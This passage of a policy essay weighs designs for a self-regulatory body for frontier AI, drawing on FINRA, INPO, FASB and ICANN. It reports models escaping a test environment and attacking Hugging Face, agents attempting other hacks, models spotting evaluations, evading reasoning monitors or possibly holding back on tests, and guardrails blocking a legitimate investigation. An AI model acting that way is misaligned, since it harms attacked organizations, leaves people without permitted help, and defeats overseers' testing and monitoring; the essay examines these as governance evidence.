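Thomas expects members to support enforcement because each company finds some rules cheaper to follow than its rivals do, and so gains when examiners enforce them. This is plausible for a rule that hurts one company much more than another, but less convincing for a rule that every member finds expensive, since all of them would gain if examiners did not enforce it.

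He would also have the body license safety officers inside the companies. Officers would be personally accountable for the required tests they signed off on, and their licenses would still be valid if they changed employers. These officers would form a committee that could warn the board directly.

### A levy on computing

Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, far more than the government normally offers. At that rate, 200 engineers would cost the body $200 million a year, not including computing for its tests. A 0.1% levy on $200 billion of computing spending would raise the same amount.

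His April plan would have charged AI developers directly. The July plan would charge the companies that sell computing, which would pass the cost on to all their customers, and Congress would set upper and lower limits for the rate. The body would then depend less on any one developer. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell computing and also develop AI models, so some of the money would still come from developers, but they could not withhold a compulsory levy when they disliked a rule.

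### Foreign and open-weight models

Hassabis would apply the same tests to every frontier model, regardless of where it was made or whether its weights are public. Under Thomas's plan for doing this, foreign companies would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them, partly because their staff could not get clearance for sensitive tests. Cloud companies and resellers could not offer a foreign closed model until the private body had certified it.

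Developers of open-weight models have little reason to cooperate, because anyone can run the models without the developers' involvement. Thomas would put the duty on the US companies that deploy such models. The supervisor would test open models at public expense and keep a register of those that passed. A company that deployed one would have to attest, under penalty, that it had not retrained the model to weaken its safeguards.

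Thomas admits that a determined individual could get hold of an unapproved model. He thinks the system would work better for businesses, which account for most use. In the long run he favors Google's idea of reciprocity, in which each country tests its own companies' models and accepts other countries' results.

### Competing private regulators

The main rival design would license several private regulators and let them compete. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argue for this design in *Regulatory Markets*. They say that statutes and court decisions are poor tools for controlling AI systems, which is why governments keep turning to technical standards bodies. But many of the choices are about values, and standards bodies have no democratic mandate to make them.

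Under one proposal, the government would decide what outcome it wants and license private regulators to achieve it. Each AI company would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, but could choose which. The government might, for instance, limit how often a model gives useful help to someone planning a biological attack. The regulators would compete to find the cheapest reliable way of staying under that limit, and a regulator that failed could lose its license.

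Thomas objects that the government could check the regulators' results only by running its own tests, which would duplicate their work. A company might also choose the most lenient regulator, much as bond issuers could shop around for a rating. The threat of losing its license should discourage a regulator from being lenient, but only if the government can spot a bad regulator before a disaster happens. That is easier for common harms, such as car accidents, than for rare catastrophes.

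In another version, membership is optional, and companies that join gain protection from lawsuits. If one member's carelessness leads the government to decertify the private regulator, every member loses that protection, so each company has reason to join a strict regulator and watch its fellow members. Thomas points out that this peer pressure would be weak in a regulator with only a few members.

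California's SB 813 uses a milder form of the same reward. It would set up a state commission to license "independent verification organizations", which could grant legal benefits to the AI companies they approved. Participation would be voluntary, so a developer that wanted to move quickly could stay out. The bill was still pending in April 2026 and would have to start again if it didn't pass before the two-year legislative session ended that year. In Congress, the revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act also rely on independent verifiers.

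### Would the incumbents keep others out?

FINRA supervises more than 3,000 firms, but an AI body might have a dozen members or fewer. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) warns against locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

Thomas replies that frontier models already cost billions of dollars to train, so the cost of following safety rules would hardly keep anyone out. Would-be competitors could also object to a rule during public comment. The cost argument is good, but a rule can favor incumbents in other ways. For example, a body of companies that sell access to closed models might write tests that open-weight models could never pass. Thomas partly guards against this by having the supervisor make the rules for open models. Hassabis would give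 open-source representatives seats on the board.

One advantage of a small membership is that outsiders can watch a dozen companies much more closely than thousands. Joseph Hoefer, of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, thinks close public review would make such a body acceptable. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), he proposes that any compulsory scheme should expire after five years unless Congress votes to renew it. By then the body would have to show that it had improved security without becoming a cartel.

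### Too much power in one private body?

Kevin Frazier, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, accepts that private experts should do much of the testing. But in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (2026), he objects to giving one private organization the power to write standards, investigate companies, judge them and keep their models off the market.

Frazier expects such a body to lose its independence, as stock exchanges and the NASD gradually did. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, said that the government would keep a loaded shotgun behind the door and hope never to use it. Self-regulation proved to have gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to review and change private rules. An AI body that could block a product worth billions would face the same demand for close supervision, which would bring the delays that self-regulation was supposed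 to avoid.

His alternative is a set of "mini-FINRAs", each under an agency that already knows the subject. One for hacking might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. CAISI would decide which models count as frontier and set a minimum standard for the tests. Decisions to punish a company or block a model would stay with a public agency, or take effect only after an agency had reviewed them.

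This would use existing expertise, but it would be awkward for a model that can both write malware and explain virology, which would need approval from several bodies. It is also unclear who would take responsibility for a model that deceives its developers, since no existing agency covers that danger. Thomas's July version meets part of Frazier's objection by leaving most suspensions and large fines to the supervisor.

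### How far could it go without Congress?

Frazier and Thomas both want a statute. Kahn writes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to supervise self-regulatory organizations, but other laws give FERC a similar role over the power grid and the FTC a similar role over horse racing. None of these laws covers AI developers, so the White House could not have made developers join a new body just by assigning it to the SEC.

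As a first step, Thomas suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, which would be exempt from antitrust law. The developers could write testing guidelines for CAISI to approve, and the government could then buy AI only from companies that followed them. Hoefer also favors a voluntary start, and points out that brokers had one too.

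The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio sees the practical case for starting with voluntary rules but wants a clear timetable for making them compulsory. The brokers' example supports setting one, since their voluntary period lasted 45 years. Until the rules became compulsory, the companies most likely to cut corners could stay out.

### Would it be strict enough?

Steele concludes from financial crises that self-regulation can be "a small part of a broader regulatory framework" but cannot replace one. *The Art of Evading Regulation* (2026), from the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, endorses this view. The credit-rating agencies' failure before 2008 supports it, though the agencies were paid to rate other companies' products and did not write rules for one another.

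FINRA's recent record gives critics more evidence. It gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" but labeled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting identified at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it has some interest in finding FINRA lax, but it worked from public records of complaints and penalties. A former head of enforcement at FINRA has said that some large brokerages find an occasional fine of several million dollars cheaper than obeying the rules.

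Thomas replies that any regulator can fall under industry's influence, and that AI companies already lobby heavily in private. A formal process would at least make their influence easier to see. That is a strong argument against leaving things as they are, but a weaker one against a public agency, which would also have to publish its proposals.

Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy think a FINRA-style body could work if its designers separate the money from the judgments. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser. In an article that the Council on Foreign Relations published, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, divide the work into three parts:

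- **Standards:** AI companies would contribute no money to the work of defining "safe" and "tested".
- **Testing tools:** The companies would pay for shared equipment and software, so that different evaluators' results were comparable.
- **Evaluations:** Public-interest institutions would run the tests, pairing national security experts with civil rights groups.

This is stricter than Thomas's plan, in which one levy pays for everything. Nguyen and colleagues also want one multiyear agreement to cover each company's funding and access to its models, including unreleased ones, so that the company cannot quietly withdraw either.

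They raise a security problem that FINRA never had: a test may reveal a new way to attack a power grid, and a body holding such results from every developer would be a target for spies. They propose sorting results into public ratings, findings shared only with the developer, and classified details, and settling these categories before the first dangerous finding. They also warn that the science of testing is immature. A certificate for a model may mean little once the developer updates the model, so they think the body should certify a company's procedures and keep monitoring.

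Some critics object to what the tests would leave out. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues that Google is helping to define which AI problems count. Thomas openly limits his proposed body to catastrophic risks, leaving out job losses and copyright. A narrow body is easier to run, but Nguyen and colleagues doubt that the public would trust one that ignored privacy and inequality. They would reserve seats on the body for public-interest groups and allied governments.

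### A standards board with no agency above it

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, opposes any AI regulator that answers to the president. He points out that AI companies already have safety frameworks and internal reviews, and that Microsoft's review of sensitive uses has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019. But no outsider checks that the companies followed their procedures, and there is no common standard to check them against. He proposes that an independent board write the standard and auditors apply it.

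His model is the International Accounting Standards Board, whose standards more than 140 jurisdictions now require. It grew out of a committee that the accounting profession set up in 1973, and its members gave up their ties to firms only in 2001. Public authorities can block appointments to its parent foundation but cannot block its standards.

The design does prevent a president from dismissing the board. But an independent board replaced the profession's committee because the SEC would not otherwise recognize its rules, and companies follow the board's standards because national regulators enforce them. An AI board would also need some public authority to enforce its standards, or a developer could ignore them. The accounting board also gave in to European governments within days in October 2008, so a government that cannot fire the members may still be able to change the rules.

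Asad Ramzanali and Anna Lenhart reach the opposite conclusion in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026). They want Congress to create a new expert agency because they think Washington has relied for too long on laws written for other industries. Thomas agrees that Congress could in theory give an agency high salaries, industry funding and faster procedures, but he doubts that it would, since it has repeatedly given these advantages to self-regulatory organizations and never to a direct regulator. *Governing AI Without Agencies* adds a legal argument for a private body: courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so companies can challenge its rules more easily. A supervised private body would avoid only part of that problem, because companies could still sue the agency that approved its rules.

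## Which lessons carry over to frontier AI, and which do not?

A feature that worked for brokers or reactors will work for frontier AI only if the conditions it depended on hold there too. INPO's grades mattered because utilities feared one another's accidents, an insurer read the grades, and the NRC could close a plant. Facts about AI companies from 2025 and 2026 let us check such conditions one at a time.

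The rule in this example and its numbers are invented. Before a developer releases a frontier model, testers must measure how much the model would help an untrained person make a biological weapon. They give two groups of volunteers a harmless stand-in task. One group may use the internet, and the other may use both the internet and the model, with its safeguards on. If the group with the model completes at least 10 percentage points more of the task, the model fails and the developer must strengthen its safeguards before release. Suppose the group without the model completes 20% of the task and the group with it completes 35%. The model fails, but the developer insists that the testers made a mistake.

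### Do AI companies share a fate?

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing whose models were responsible, and OpenAI confirmed on July 21 that they were its own, according to *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026). One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

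Business customers do not seem to have punished OpenAI for the attack. Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reported figures from Ramp, a corporate-card company whose data cover more than 70,000 US businesses. In July Anthropic had almost 44% of this market and OpenAI almost 40%, but OpenAI was growing faster in the third quarter, just after the attack. Ramp's economist attributed much of this to GPT-5.6 Sol. The data leave out many large companies, and OpenAI might have grown faster still without the incident. Even so, the figures show no sign of customers leaving OpenAI, let alone the whole industry.

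The economist also blamed weak demand for Anthropic's Fable 5 on its price and on data-storage requirements that he attributed to regulators. Anthropic had told users that it must keep their data for 30 days. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) reported that by October the two companies were competing over promises not to keep customers' data at all. Unlike a utility with its own region, an AI company can gain customers when a competitor faces an extra requirement.

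Hugging Face's response to the attack is another awkward example. Its staff first tried to investigate with Anthropic's models, but safety guardrails blocked much of the work. Fortune (2026) reported that they then switched to an open model from Z.ai, a Chinese company. An accident at a different American developer had caused the attack, and Anthropic's guardrails led Hugging Face to use a model whose developer would be outside any likely US body.

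Politics gives the companies more of a common interest. On July 23, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require every large developer to be able to shut down its most powerful models on government orders. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the bill cites the hack as an example, although the bill's draft is dated three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. In September, the White House Accord also applied the same commitments to all six companies, regardless of their records.

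OpenAI also faced some peer pressure. John Schulman, chief scientist at the rival company Thinking Machines, publicly asked it for a detailed transcript of the attack. An executive at Replit, which makes AI coding tools, told Forlini that the industry's survival depended on understanding the attack. OpenAI promised a technical report. By the end of July, Anthropic had disclosed that its own models had breached three organizations (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*). However, Schulman had no power to send a team of 20 people to investigate, as INPO could have done.

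Shared fate would probably be stronger for biological weapons. If investigators traced an attack to one company's model, governments would likely restrict every company's models. That gives developers a reason to support the illustrative rule, but less reason to delay their own model by two months when a rival is about to release one. Peer pressure alone would therefore be a weak way to enforce the rule.

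### Is there an equivalent of the unplanned shutdown?

When a reactor shuts down automatically, everyone in the control room knows, so shutdowns are easy to count and hard to hide. But AI incidents are often discovered only because somebody searches through old records.

Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, reported in late September that AI agents had tried to hack the website of Canada's national library and archives on May 28 and June 9. Four months after the first attempt, Transluce could not confidently say whose agents they were, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). Counting incidents also penalizes honesty, because a company that searches its records carefully will look more dangerous than one that doesn't.

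A legal duty to report would help, but how much depends on its wording. The AI Kill Switch Act would require reports only of certain serious events, such as ten deaths, $100 million in damage or a model hiding its abilities from monitors, and it exempts events that occur during structured testing. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026), the Hugging Face attack began in an internal evaluation. A developer could therefore argue that the bill would not have required a report of that attack, even though the bill names it.

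Test scores are an alternative, but models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, reported more signs that the model recognized evaluations. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass and then behave differently with customers.

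This problem makes passes less reliable than failures. In the illustration, the volunteers with the model did 15 points better, and a model cannot give that much help unless it has the ability. If they had done only 2 points better, the model might have lacked the ability, or it might have held back. A private body could therefore rely on a failed test to delay a release, but it should not treat a pass as proof of safety. Khan complains more broadly that even chemical and biological dangers have no agreed methods of evaluation.

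The most promising substitute for reactor shutdowns as a safety metric may be the effort skilled outsiders need to break a model's safeguards. Testers at Britain's AI Security Institute took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). If the same team tested every new model with similar effort, its results would show whether safeguards were improving. Those results would still depend on the testers' skill, and they would reveal little about dangers that come from the model itself rather than from a malicious user.

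The lesson about publishing results carries over well, because Transluce needed evidence outside the companies' control, just as the academics who exposed the Nasdaq dealers did.

### Would insurers price the risk?

Serious reactor accidents are too rare to give NEIL, the nuclear owners' insurer, much of a claims history, so it relies partly on INPO's grades. A shortage of past disasters therefore doesn't rule out insurance for AI.

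The larger difference is who suffers the loss. NEIL covers losses that the plant's owner would otherwise bear. If somebody used a model to make a biological weapon, strangers would suffer nearly all the harm, and the developer would pay only if a court held it liable. Khan points out that OpenAI's June blueprint for federal law supports liability for severe harms but does not specify the standard of care, who could sue, or whether following the rules would protect a company. An insurer cannot price this liability while it is unclear whether the developer would owe anything.

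It would also struggle to estimate the odds. Take an invented case in which an attack would cost $100 billion and the developer would have to pay all of it:

| Yearly chance of an attack | Average yearly loss |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 million |

Nobody can yet say which row is closest to the true odds, and a tenfold error in the odds means a tenfold error in the premium. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that insurers including WR Berkley and Great American had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI liabilities from their policies.

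Insurers should find ordinary losses easier to cover than catastrophes. One such loss is the cost of cleaning up after a model breaks into another company's systems. For catastrophes, Congress could require developers to help pay for one another's accidents, as it did for nuclear reactor owners. If five developers had to split a $100 billion loss equally, each would owe $20 billion, including the four that did not cause it. That would give developers some of the financial stake in their rivals' safety that the market does not provide, although they might go bankrupt before paying.

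### Could CAISI check a private body's work?

CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). IFP, a think tank, puts the center's current funding at about $15 million by including part of a temporary loan.

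IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, the supervisor's $10 million would pay for 28 people and leave almost nothing for computing. Britain's AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff. The private body in Thomas's proposal might spend $200 million a year on 200 engineers, which is 20 times its supervisor's budget.

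A supervisor does not need to be as large as the body it supervises, and because there are so few companies to cover, 28 people could check a sample of tests. In the illustration, CAISI could repeat the disputed test with new volunteers. It would need help from other agencies, because IFP expects tests for biological dangers to draw on experts at the Energy and Homeland Security departments. But a team this small could not repeat every important test before every release and also monitor what companies do with unreleased models.

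Funding is the easier problem to fix. The administration has asked Congress for $27 million for the 2027 fiscal year. IFP thinks CAISI needs $84 million, roughly the price of one F-35 fighter, to do everything the government has asked of it. Congress could also make the office more secure by writing it into law. The House science committee approved a bill to do this in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

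Independence may be harder to provide. According to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, one director lost the job within days of being hired in April, CAISI has had no permanent head since the next one resigned, and the center has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Some people think this could bring the center more influence and money. But if a supervisor publishes nothing, outsiders can't see whether it is checking the private body's work or approving whatever it receives.

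The government's own testing has a similar weakness. Under the June executive order, the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard for dangerous hacking skills and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends adding outside assessors from federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centers do not depend on AI companies for money, so they could also check a private body's biological tests while CAISI grows.

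### Does a small membership help?

Khan counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States. The government could inspect that few companies directly, which removes one of the original reasons for self-regulation, the cost of federal inspection. Khan argues that direct inspection might be faster than building a network of private assessors, and easier to keep independent. The need for expertise is still a good reason to delegate, because the companies hold much of the relevant knowledge.

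A small group can police its members more closely, but it can also collude more easily. The Nasdaq dealers show that members' ability to see one another's conduct matters as much as the size of the group. Some stocks had more than fifty dealers, yet the quoting convention held because every dealer could instantly see who had broken it. AI companies can see one another's prices and release dates, but not one another's safety tests. Left alone, they would find it easier to coordinate on raising prices or delaying releases than on careful testing.

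Inspections could change this by showing members how carefully the others test. INPO inspects with staff borrowed from other utilities, which have few trade secrets. An AI company would be much less willing to let a rival's engineers examine an unreleased model. In the illustration, the developer might suspect that borrowed testers had failed its model to delay it. The opposite problem is just as likely, since testers may be lenient if they know their own company's model is next.

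The NASD's 1996 reforms are a better model, because they took individual cases away from member firms and gave them to permanent staff. The case for doing this is even stronger in a body with only five members. Such a body would also have trouble expelling anyone, and if fees were equal, it would lose a fifth of its income when one member stopped paying. Thomas's proposed levy on computing would solve the funding problem but would not make it easier to expel a member.

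### How far would AI move during an SEC review?

The SEC can take up to 240 days to decide on a contested FINRA rule. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In November 2026, METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would double about twice in 240 days.

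The calculation has three steps:

1. A doubling takes 3.6 × 30.4 = about 109.5 days.
2. In 240 days there are 240 ÷ 109.5 = about 2.19 doublings.
3. The horizon therefore grows by a factor of 2^2.19, or about 4.6.

METR found that public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours. If the trend continued through a full SEC review, that would become about 123 hours, or three working weeks. Other waiting periods give these results:

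| Procedure | Time | Growth in the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Government access to a model before release, under the June order | Up to 30 days | 1.2 times |
| SEC's ordinary deadline for a rule | 45 days | 1.3 times |
| SEC's longest deadline | 240 days | 4.6 times |
| A full year, less than FINRA's projections rule has taken since its board vote | 365 days | 10 times |

These figures measure performance on software engineering, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* stresses, so they do not show that models become 4.6 times more dangerous in eight months. A model could improve quickly at programming without becoming much more useful to someone making a weapon. Epoch AI, a research group, has found a clear acceleration on several measures but warns that it may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check. The longest horizons are also the hardest to measure. METR (2026) reported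 in February that most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less, so it has had to build longer ones.

The trend may not last either. If it continued for 12 years, the horizon would be about a trillion times longer, which is not a sound basis for planning.

Rules for a fast-moving technology don't all need to change quickly. The duty to test a model for help with biological weapons could stay the same for years, while the tasks, the method and the 10-point threshold would need frequent revision. The agency would first have to approve the duty and set limits on the changes. An AI body could then make these updates the way FINRA changes its fees, with immediate effect unless the agency suspends them. Courts might still object to a private rule that binds companies before an agency has agreed to it, so the limits would have to be fairly tight.

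### The biological-weapons rule in four kinds of body

The four historical forms would handle the failed test in the illustration quite differently:

| Form | Who drafts the test? | Who can block the release? | What can the developer do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | The body's staff, with the agency's approval | The body, subject to the agency's review | Appeal within the body, then to the agency and a federal court |
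| FASB | An independent full-time board | Only the public agency that recognizes the standard | Dispute how the agency applied the standard, or lobby to change it |
| INPO | The body's staff, with experts from other developers | Nobody, unless a public regulator has that power | Argue with the evaluators |
| ICANN | A working group of developers, customers and others | Companies that have agreed by contract not to distribute models that fail | Ask the board to reconsider, then go to arbitrators |

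The FINRA form is the clearest answer, but its appeals would need to work differently. A brokerage that FINRA wants to expel can now stay open until the SEC has had a chance to review its case. If a developer could release its model during an appeal, the decision might come too late. Even if the company runs the model on its own servers and can withdraw it, it cannot take back instructions that users have already copied. The model should therefore stay unreleased while the agency decides, and the agency should have to decide quickly.

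OpenAI's blueprint takes nearly the opposite approach. CAISI would test models before release but could not block them, and a developer could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan objects that this would weaken the testing requirement most when CAISI was busiest. Similarly, a FINRA rule counts as approved if the SEC misses its deadline, but the SEC can amend a bad rule later. For a dangerous model, Khan suggests a short extension instead of automatic permission.

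Under the FASB form, the people who write the test would not work for any company in the industry. That matters because outside companies already write such tests. In October 2026 the data company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark to help agencies judge models' risks in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Meta, which develops frontier models, had bought 49% of Scale the year before. Meta's stake doesn't make the benchmark bad, but the FASB would not let its members keep such a tie.

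FASB's openness would be harder to copy, because a published draft of a biological test could help developers train their models to pass and might give useful information to an attacker. The board could publish the method and the threshold but keep the tasks secret. The developer in the illustration would then probably lobby Congress for a 20-point threshold, under which its model would pass, much as companies fought the rule on stock options.

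The INPO form would probably give the developer the most useful advice, because experienced people from other companies would explain what was wrong with its safeguards. But the developer could ignore the advice and release the model the next day, and no US agency has the kind of power over AI models that the NRC used to shut down the Peach Bottom nuclear plant.

Under the ICANN form, the cloud companies that distribute models could agree by contract to refuse any that failed. Google, Microsoft and Amazon would then enforce a rule against their competitors, and sometimes against themselves. A developer that won its case before arbitrators might still not get permission to release its model. Dot Registry won an independent review against ICANN and $235,000 in fees, but ICANN still denied it the domains it wanted, according to CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*.

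### Foreign developers, open models and the ICANN precedent

None of these arrangements would cover a developer that stayed outside the US body and published its model's weights. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the best closed ones by some months. If a US model failed the biological test today, an untested open model might give the same help within a year. The rule would still allow time to prepare, for example to improve vaccines and screen orders for synthetic DNA, but it could not by itself stop the ability from spreading.

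Reporting rules have a similar gap. Khan points out that a developer cannot observe incidents once other people run its model on their own machines. Thomas's idea of putting duties on US businesses that deploy open models would help with ordinary customers, but a person planning an attack has no reason to comply.

ICANN can make rules across borders because almost everyone wants to share its single root for domain names, and a registry left out of that root is nearly useless. An AI model, however, works just as well without a safety certificate. The closest equivalent to the root is the supply of advanced chips and large data centers, which governments can control far more easily than a private body can.

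Sophia Bekele, who wrote the CircleID article, also argues that ICANN's mandate is too narrow to copy, because ICANN coordinates addresses and has avoided regulating what people do with them. Her harsher claims about ICANN's conduct deserve caution, since she runs DotConnectAfrica, which lost its long fight for the .africa domain. But her point about the mandate is sound. Charles Mok, the researcher she was criticizing, agreed in reply that ICANN could not be a model for AI, though he thought AI governance should still learn from ICANN's inclusion of civil society.

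ICANN declined to take sides when Ukraine asked it to revoke Russia's domains. A body that judges whether AI models are safe would not have that option, because its job would require it to reject some models, including some from powerful countries.

Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) compared international bodies for aviation, nuclear energy, climate science, physics research and finance as possible guides for AI, but its case studies did not include ICANN. It concluded that asking which governance functions AI needs is more useful than choosing one institution to imitate. Governments are far from agreeing on those functions. According to Bekele, 88 signatories, including the United States and China, backed a declaration on AI at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, but the US delegation rejected "global governance of AI" there.

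A shared test is a more realistic goal. If the American and British institutes used the same method to measure how much a model helps with biological weapons, a developer could test its model once and each government could set its own threshold. International accounting standards spread in much the same way.
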